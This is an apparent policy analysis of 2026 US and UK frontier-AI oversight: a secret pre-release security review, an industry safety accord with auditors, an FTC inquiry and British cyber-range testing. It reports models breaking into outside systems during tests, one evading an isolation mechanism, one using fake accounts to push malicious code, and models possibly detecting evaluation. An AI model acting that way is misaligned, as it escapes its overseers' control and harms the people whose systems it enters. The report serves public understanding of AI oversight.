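The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall below the threshold, although CAISI might still test it under its separate agreements. The threshold is also classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company may have to ask the government whether its model meets the threshold.

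The NSA's director can designate a model without the developer's consent, but must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. In practice, the NSA can examine an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. Under the order, designation creates no duties for the company but makes it eligible for the next steps, which it can decline.

The 30 days in the third step run up to the model's release to "other trusted partners", and the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else. If a company gave the government the full 30 days and then held a preview as long as GPT-5.6's, the public would get the model 43 days after the government did. News reports often described this step as a 30-day review before release. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026),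 for example, opens that way, though it later quotes the order's exact wording.

The order does not specify who prevails if a company and the government disagree about a trusted partner, and it does not provide for a decision at the end of the review. Two weeks before the signing, people familiar with the draft said it put off deciding what to do if officials found a model dangerous, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026). The signed order does not settle this either. Under the order alone, a company could launch a model on day 31 even if it had been told the day before that the model was a serious threat.

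### What the ban on licensing prevents

Sacks relied on Section 3(c), which states that nothing "in this section" shall be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. This prevents officials from citing the review as legal grounds for blocking a launch, and it would help a company sued or prosecuted for skipping it.

But the clause is narrower than Sacks suggested. It limits how officials may interpret one section of the order, and does not stop them from requiring a licence under another law. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. If export law covers hosted models, the licence requirement did not conflict with section 3(c).

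A company would also struggle to enforce the clause, because under section 5(c) the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Trump or a later president could delete section 3(c) with another order. Congress could give companies firmer protection by writing the same words into a statute.

### What is known of the finished framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day White House staff went through the final version with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. They did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so even the companies that attended were relying largely on memory, Axios found in September.

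Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from unnamed people who were briefed. They told Axios that a covered model is closed-source (the developer does not release its weights), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. One source summarized the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The classified benchmark may define them more precisely, but more than a month after the briefing, developers told Axios that they still had questions about which models were covered, whom to contact and who would do the reviewing.

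Officials from several parts of the administration join the review. During it, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of everyone who uses it. These precautions are sensible because someone who stole an unreleased model from the government could use it before anyone had prepared for it.

Under another rule, Axios wrote, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, but it did not say whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of its unreleased models, which earlier proposals for AI rules often overlooked. But the executive order's request for protections against insiders appears in its passage on government access, so the rule may only limit which federal employees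 can use the model.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to launch as possible. Testers then see what customers will get, with the real safeguards in place. But the developer has little time left for major changes, and the review comes too late to prevent accidents earlier in development. In the spring, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests that involved an unreleased model.

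The Hugging Face incident also drew attention to a gap in the framework, which according to Axios has no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes real-world harm. Asked about this, a White House official said only that the administration was still working with industry to carry out the framework.

### Why open models are exempt

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Axios, it also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting these models after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption for Politico in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

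Exempting open models is odd if the purpose of the review is to find dangerous abilities before criminals get them. A review before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall published weights.

The administration had practical reasons for exempting open models, though. The open models that worry US officials most come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which would be very unlikely to volunteer for a review involving the NSA. Covering open models would mainly have delayed American ones, which compete with the Chinese models for users. CAISI can also test an open model without anyone's permission once its weights are published. The exemption would become much harder to defend if an American company planned to publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos.

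Nvidia staff attended the 4 August meetings. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who champions open models, had met Trump and Lutnick in Washington the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The article does not say whether he asked for the exemption.

Not all developers of open models welcomed it. Some told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. They feared that customers would see closed models as "government-approved" and avoid theirs. The worry is reasonable for cautious buyers such as banks, but the companies also avoid a delay of up to 30 days, which may matter more to a developer trying to catch up.

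### The lawsuit over the text

The order requires a classified benchmark, but it does not classify the framework or require its publication. Many observers had expected to read the framework, but a White House official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" documents to everyone just because they were unclassified.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The group argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release products and which customers got them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

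Protect Democracy's court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), added that the framework appeared to be unclassified, since officials had acknowledged it and shown it to private companies. The group asked for a quick answer because new models were already going through the review. Others also had to make decisions without seeing the rules, including California legislators who were considering their own AI standards.

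According to the filing, the government had acted without any apparent authority from Congress. Officials do not need a statute to ask a company for help, so this objection is weak if the review is purely voluntary, but much stronger if companies cannot safely refuse.

The White House science office (OSTP) released the first documents within two weeks, but officials had blacked out nearly everything in the 132 pages. Marcus (2026) could learn little from them beyond the names of two officials involved, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

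On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework itself and documents naming the trusted partners. On 30 October ONCD replied for all the agencies that it would release none of the 30 records it had found, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government did have to describe what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list:

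| Withheld record | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order, 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations, including legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

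ONCD wrote that disclosure could do "grave damage" to national security, and that no part could be separated out and safely released. It based this on the exemption for classified information, which seems to conflict with the official's remark in August implying that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified the document later, or it may contain the secret threshold. If the threshold is the reason, they could presumably black it out and release the rest.

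The draft order of 24 May, dated three days after the cancelled signing, is the only record the government offered on the legal basis for the review. It includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department lawyers who advise on the executive's powers. Their advice might show whether the administration thinks it could make the review compulsory.

By 6 November the government had not released any of the framework's text, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding it.

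### The reviews since August

Axios reported on 9 September that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's highest level of hacking risk. GPT-5.6 had fallen short of that level, so a threshold that excluded Astra would make little sense. Curi reported in October that the Commerce Department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The 28 withheld messages provide some official evidence of how the process works. In them, the government told AI companies which partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model. ONCD said the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to it for national security purposes. This account closely matches what OpenAI's executives told reporters about the GPT-5.6 preview.

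The first message is dated 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview began and five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore clearing partners before they had finished writing the rules. The last message is dated 17 September, two days after Protect Democracy narrowed its request, so that date may only mark the end of the government's search.

Bot Mutiny notes that the government's letter does not say which models the framework covers or which companies take part. That leaves unclear how officials handled GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, including whether they used the full 30 days or objected to any customer.

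### Whether the review is a licence in practice

Some critics consider the review too weak, while others consider it too burdensome. Senator Bernie Sanders said in June that the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the idea that it was voluntary a "continuing fiction". In August he told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything President Biden had done.

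Sanders is right that the order lets a company ignore the review and does not tell officials what to do about a dangerous model. Thierer also has a point, though it depends on what companies expect to happen if they ignore the review. The June order against Anthropic gives them reason to worry.

The withheld messages support Thierer's view. If a company's early customers must wait for an official to clear them, the company is in roughly the position of a licence applicant, at least until the general release. But the messages do not show that companies had to accept the government's choices, or that anyone threatened a company that disagreed. The administration replies, as it did with GPT-5.6, that companies need no permission. A leading developer could settle the matter by declining the review, launching a covered model and seeing what the government did.

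In some ways the review is worse for companies than a licence. A drug company that applies to the FDA can read the standards beforehand, gets reasons if the agency refuses, and can challenge the refusal in court. The AI review uses a secret threshold and produces no formal refusal that a developer could appeal. In return, the developer keeps the legal right to launch without approval, which a drug company does not have and which is valuable if the government respects it.

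Frazier and Rozenshtein had hoped an order would replace private phone calls with stable rules. The written framework is probably an improvement for the companies that have seen it, but everyone else still has to rely on what insiders tell reporters.

### Who benefits from the secrecy

Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the text published. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Smaller developers worried that those companies were shaping the market for everyone.

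Companies that were briefed on the rules have a real but limited advantage. OpenAI or Google can plan a launch around the review, prepare the secure environment and line up partners who are likely to be approved. A smaller company whose model unexpectedly crosses the threshold would have to work all this out while its competitors were already selling. But Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework, so most small developers are unlikely to face the delay. The secrecy could most hurt the few companies that are close to the frontier but were not invited to the briefing.

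The framework may affect customers more widely. A security firm that gets a covered model a month early can sell better protection than a rival that has to wait, and the rival cannot read the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Foreign governments are in a similar position, and Axios could not establish whether any of them would qualify.

Confidentiality has legitimate uses here. Publishing a list of trusted partners would show hackers which organisations had a powerful model, and a company's customer list is valuable to its competitors. Neither reason justifies hiding the criteria for choosing partners, or the rules on how long officials may keep a model and what happens if they find a problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours stronger AI rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook".

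Some members of Congress want to move the review out of the security agencies. Representative Lori Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. She told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

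## The September 2026 accord, outside auditors and the consumer-protection inquiry

The 30-day review examines one model at a time, shortly before its release, so it does little about accidents during earlier testing. In the summer of 2026, several leading developers disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on how they would control all their models, from training onwards. By then the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened an investigation backed by much stronger legal powers.

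### Break-ins during testing

Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company said it had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. According to Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

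The administration responded with self-regulation to what Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". At the White House that day, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The same day, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

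### What the six companies signed

Trump posted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on Truth Social. In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, but the administration uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI. An executive order signed the same day made this the government's preferred term in official documents, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The accord therefore applies to models that companies already sell.

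webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the accord's text. Trump signed the accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Amazon did not sign, and neither did Microsoft, although Microsoft builds frontier models and lets CAISI test them.

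The one-page document describes "four layers of controls and audits". The companies agreed on dates for them at a meeting with officials on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out from a White House statement:

| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date added in December |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
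| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have it assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The controls are supposed to cover hacking, biological and chemical threats. They are also supposed to keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways, the promise that most directly addresses the summer's incidents. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

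Deutscher points out that the six companies had already adopted several of these practices. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a safety committee since 2024, so the fourth layer was in place there when its model broke into Hugging Face. A committee can act only on the information it receives, so the accord may help if it makes internal teams and outside auditors report directly to the board, bypassing executives who would prefer to launch.

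A company that breaks its promises faces no penalty under the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's description seems more accurate, since in September the companies had not said when they would carry out any of their promises.

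### The task force and its deadlines

The Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton chairs, had to write a schedule for carrying out the page of promises. Its members include Vance and Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice chairs who attended the December meeting were FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic.

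The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI's rapid development. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers at its first official meeting. The advisers are to evaluate risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, in biosecurity, and in "model control and accountability", the subject of the accord.

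The December deadlines require fairly little. As Stan observes, there is no date by which the auditors must finish their work, so a company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. The board committees need only "aim" to meet. Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing a date carries no penalty.

The order of the deadlines is also odd, since each company must hire an auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. This could work well if the auditors help make the standards testable, but more likely some auditors will spend their first weeks not knowing what to audit.

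Dates are still useful because, by New Year's Day, anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

### What an auditor would examine

Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This is narrower than assessing whether a model is safe. If a company designed its controls to do little, an auditor could still truthfully report that they work as intended.

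An auditor could try to reach the internet from a test computer that is supposed to be isolated. In the tests that went wrong in the summer, this check might well have caught Anthropic's configuration mistake. OpenAI's case is harder because the company had a mechanism for isolating the model, and the model got around it. An auditor who only confirmed that the mechanism was switched on would have passed it. To find the weakness, the auditor would have had to attack the mechanism, preferably with a model as capable as the one it was meant to contain.

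That kind of audit requires rare skills and access to unreleased models. The accord lets a company use an "evaluator" instead of an auditor, so it could choose a specialist testing firm over an accounting firm. This is sensible, but the firms with the right skills often already work for the developers, which makes their independence harder to judge.

Auditors also need a standard. Deutscher mentions one that AIUC, a startup, released in 2025 with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large corporations. The signatories plan to develop their own standards at their regular meetings. They know the technology best, but they would be writing the standards for auditors that each company hires and presumably pays itself.

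Companies also pay for their own financial audits, and those audits are still useful. But investors can sue an accounting firm that approves false accounts, and in the United States a public board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. AI auditors under the accord face no comparable liability or inspection, so a lenient auditor would risk little except its reputation, while a strict one could lose the contract.

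The findings go to the board committee. None of the four layers requires a company to publish them or send them to the government, although the signatories wrote that the audits would give customers and the public confidence. A hospital that buys Claude may learn that Anthropic has an auditor but not what the auditor found.

Keeping full reports private makes sense because a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help attackers. A company could still publish what the auditor had access to, how many serious failures the auditor found and whether the company has fixed them. Without this information, outsiders depend on the directors, whose independence varies. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes, so directors who displeased him could lose their seats.

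### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC can demand answers that the accord lets companies withhold. It began investigating over the summer and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. It wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, which makes it less likely that this was another attack on Anthropic alone.

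The legal basis for the consumer-protection inquiry is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in almost every industry. A practice is deceptive if a company's claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

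Deception looks easier to prove than unfairness. If a developer had told customers that it kept dangerous tests isolated, knowing that it often did not, the claim would be misleading even if nobody was hurt. To treat the break-ins as an unfair practice, the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers, perhaps through exposed personal data, and the organisations that the models entered were not necessarily the developer's customers.

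The commission can compel documents, written answers and sworn testimony. A company may ask the commission to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the commission has to go to a federal court to enforce the demand.

But the FTC usually acts after a product is on sale or a claim has been made, and it has no general power to approve models before release. It also usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. Most cases end in a settlement, typically lasting 20 years, in which the company agrees to change its conduct. If the company breaks the settlement, it can be fined more than $50,000 per violation. The harshest remedy is an order to delete models, which the FTC imposed in 2021 on Everalbum, a photo app company that had built facial-recognition models from users' pictures. Deletion suits cases about misused data, so it would be a surprising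 response to a badly isolated test, but the commission's interest in privacy policies makes it possible.

A settlement could turn the accord's layers into legal duties. Facebook, now Meta, paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier FTC order on privacy. The new order required an independent privacy committee of the board and an outside assessor who reported to that committee. The FTC could approve or remove the assessor, who could not rely mainly on management's assurances. These requirements closely resemble the accord's third and fourth layers, except that Facebook could not quietly choose a friendlier assessor.

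Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. Developers might also conclude that it is safer to disclose less, since much of what the public knows about the incidents comes from the companies. But hiding a serious failure from customers could itself be deceptive. The FTC could help by being more lenient with developers that disclose failures promptly and fully.

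Ferguson leads the agency that is investigating two of the six signatories, and he helped negotiate deadlines with all six. There is no public evidence that he has offered anyone gentler treatment in exchange for cooperation, but a company under investigation has an obvious reason to be agreeable at the task force's meetings.

### Easier to check than the promises of 2023

The accord is voluntary, like the commitments President Biden obtained in 2023. More companies joined Biden's commitments, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). All of the accord's six signatories except xAI had made those commitments in 2023.

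The accord's promises are easier to check than those made in 2023, because whether a company has an auditor on 31 December is less open to dispute than whether it has tested a model thoroughly enough. The accord also covers training and internal use, where the summer's failures happened. It is weaker on openness, because the December schedule requires the companies only to announce a roadmap, whereas in 2023 they promised to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limits.

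Deception law gives both sets of promises a little force. If a company announced that an independent auditor had examined its controls when none had, the FTC would have a fairly simple case, provided the claim mattered to customers. But the FTC would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the word the accord uses. A company would be legally safer if it openly abandoned the accord than if it pretended to follow it.

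A stronger sanction, the possible return of export controls, backs the promises Anthropic made in June. The accord contains no such threat, but all six companies know that officials still have the powers they used in June.

The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". In 2023, Biden introduced a compulsory reporting duty about three months after securing voluntary commitments. The 120 days given to Trump's task force end around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the second deadline, so it should know which companies have kept their promises before it decides whether to recommend a law.

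## Britain's testing institute and the US request to go first

Most frontier models come from American companies, and British law does not require those companies to show a model to anyone before release. The British government still tests many of the models, with the developers' permission. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make Britain wait until US agencies had tested new models. It reportedly dropped the request within weeks.

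### Why developers let Britain test

Britain set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and cannot block a release. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading developers have voluntarily given the institute early access, and cites Bloomberg's description of it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

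Developers also benefit from the testing. The institute's staff are good at breaking safeguards, and OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks they found in GPT-5.6 before its general release. A government's test results are also more believable than a company's own, as they were for Mythos Preview. Developers may also hope that a government they cooperate with will be slower to regulate them.

The drawback is that the institute needs to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. It has still published results unflattering to them, including how quickly it found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

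Besides safeguards, the institute tests what models can do and how they behave when they work alone. One of its two measures of hacking ability is a set of 70 separate tasks at four levels of difficulty. On these, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the best closed models from four to five months earlier, according to The Decoder. At the start of 2025, open models were six to ten months behind.

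The other method is a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising attacks. The Last Ones, the network that Mythos Preview took over in April, is a range with about 20 machines and weak defences. By the summer several models could complete it, so the institute needed something harder.

### Zero Energy, a better-defended network

UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a new range called Zero Energy, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

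The model began with a connection to the network but no login for the company's systems. Its goal was to gain administrator control of the Windows machines in the research division. It received no other instructions and no human help.

This range was harder than the earlier one for several reasons. The designers had not planted a way in, so nobody knew beforehand whether a route existed. The research division was separate from the corporate and management systems, much of the internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and automatic security software ran on the machines.

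Other conditions helped the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones from the institute's technical report:

- OpenAI's hacking safeguards were off.
- No security team, human or AI, was watching for an attack or responding to one.
- A set of Windows protections was off because it worked badly on the simulated machines.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
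- A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world.

The last of these matters most for interpreting the result. The models took over the research division from a better starting position than the designers had intended, which shows less ability than breaking in from outside would.

It is less clear whether Zero Energy was easier or harder to attack than a real company's network. It was small and ran entirely on its own machines, whereas most companies now rely on cloud services for logins and security. But it had no careless employees or forgotten old servers, which real attackers often exploit.

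### Twelve successes in twelve runs

The two newest models succeeded in every run they completed, and the older one never did:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, counting only the use of the model. A criminal would also have to get past OpenAI's safeguards or steal the weights.

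Twelve runs is a small sample. A model with a 78% success rate would still succeed in all twelve about 5% of the time (0.78<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.05), so the true success rate could be somewhat below 100%, though it is very unlikely to be below half.

GPT-5.6 Sol had done better on The Last Ones than any other model in the institute's earlier comparison, including Claude Mythos 5, yet it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Sol presumably had the same lucky starting position as the newer models, so the configuration mistake does not explain the gap. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

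The institute also reported that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Zorz adds that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results, and that the institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### How the test bore on OpenAI's rating

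Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* that OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking by 2 September. OpenAI's policy rates a model Critical if it can attack many well-defended real systems without help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Zero Energy is mainly evidence about the second, because the models were given only a goal and had to work out their own approach against a fairly well-defended network. It is weaker evidence about the first, because it involved one simulated company rather than many real systems. UK AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical.

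An outside test of GPT-6 Astra by the security company Irregular had been less alarming. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible if Zero Energy, which had some protections off and a configuration mistake, was not fully hardened. Either result alone would give a misleading picture of the model, so it helps to have more than one tester.

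The British test did not measure what ordinary customers could do. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but a patient attacker can keep rewording a request, at least until OpenAI notices and restricts the account.

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, from 10 to 13 November, and published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. The NCSC then urged organisations to reassess their risks. Officials and OpenAI could use the findings before the public could, which is a large part of the purpose of early access.

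### The request of September 2026

Less than two months before that test, it was unclear whether the institute would see new American models before release. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from ONCD, one of the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

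According to Stan, a senior administration official gave Politico two reasons. The first was to make sure that US systems were secure before the models went to partners. The second was that "they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

If the policy was that old, it had not stopped UK AISI from testing Fable 5's safeguards before the model's June launch. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Claude Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model the institute did not test before release. Anthropic launched it on 1 September, more than three weeks before the request became public. US officials may have asked Anthropic privately by that date, or the company may have withheld the model from the institute because it was limiting Mythos 5.1 to American organisations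 anyway. Anthropic said at the launch that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners quickly. It declined to comment to Politico on the request.

What OpenAI did is less clear. The company declined to comment to Bloomberg, and the press accounts do not name any model it withheld.

British ministers avoided a public quarrel. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, and de Zoete acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied the administration in private. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision and that the institute could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Trump's representatives and the two companies named in the original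 request did not immediately comment (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*).

OpenAI had clearly resumed giving UK AISI access by 10 November, when the institute began testing the unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra. There is less evidence about Anthropic. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), UK AISI wrote only that it expected to test other developers' models in the future.

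### What Britain and its allies stood to lose

Without the institute, fewer outsiders could check what Anthropic said about its new model, which it again released in two forms, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model has the strongest overall hacking abilities of any the company had released, and that there was no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. UK AISI was among the testers most likely to find one, given its progress with Fable 5.

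Anthropic gave an outside evaluator, METR (2026), access to the model for ten business days, and METR assessed how well it could do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the published summary. The assessment was useful, but it was not a substitute for having a government team try to break the safeguards.

American government testing could not fully replace the British work either, at least for the public, because CAISI no longer publishes its research. If only CAISI sees a model before release, people outside the government may learn nothing from the test.

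Independent testers can also disagree with a company about what a result means. In a British evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute both judged it the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models might have been trained better, or they might have detected that they were being tested. A customer would want to know which, and the company has an obvious reason to prefer the first explanation.

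Britain also needs time to prepare. If open models reach the level of today's best closed ones in four to five months, an early look at a closed model gives a government about that long to warn its hospitals and banks. The forty days between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal were between a quarter and a third of that time. The real loss was probably smaller, because British officials already knew much about earlier Mythos models, and open models were further behind closed ones on simulated networks than on separate tasks.

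Allies without a strong testing institute of their own depend partly on what Britain publishes, so delaying Britain delays them too. The request also gave less trusted allies little reason to expect early access, since it would make one of Washington's closest intelligence partners wait.

### The American case for going first

The administration's concern was reasonable. A model with its safeguards off can search for unknown flaws in American software, and any government that knows about those flaws could use them to spy. Britain is an unlikely opponent, but if it gets a model automatically, other governments will ask for the same. Each extra group of testers also adds accounts that someone could misuse, and the incident with the real developer shows that a test can cause harm.

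However, a developer can monitor what outside testers do with a hosted model and cut off their access. Keeping British testers out also would not stop anyone from stealing a model directly from its developer, which may be the easier target. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models.

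Making Britain wait would also probably do little to secure American systems. Testers in both countries can use a hosted model at once, and the two governments largely rely on the same commercial software, so fixing a flaw that British testers found would protect American agencies too. A short American head start might still make sense for flaws in software that only the US government uses.

How long Britain has to test a model before its release depends heavily on the length of the American head start. If a company submits a model 30 days before launch and American testers take the full 30 days that the US review allows, the British institute gets it on the same day as the public. With a head start of one week, Britain would still have 23 days. The November test of GPT-6.2 Astra took only four days, but the institute had already built the network and would need longer to examine safeguards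 thoroughly.

### Access without a guarantee

Britain had done most of what a government can do to make voluntary testing work. It had hired capable staff, funded them and shown developers that the tests were useful. It still lost access to at least one model, apparently because of a request from the US, which had no legal power to make the developers comply. Butcher calls the request an order, but no public information shows that it had a legal basis. The developers still had good reason to take it seriously, because it came three months after the order against Fable 5.

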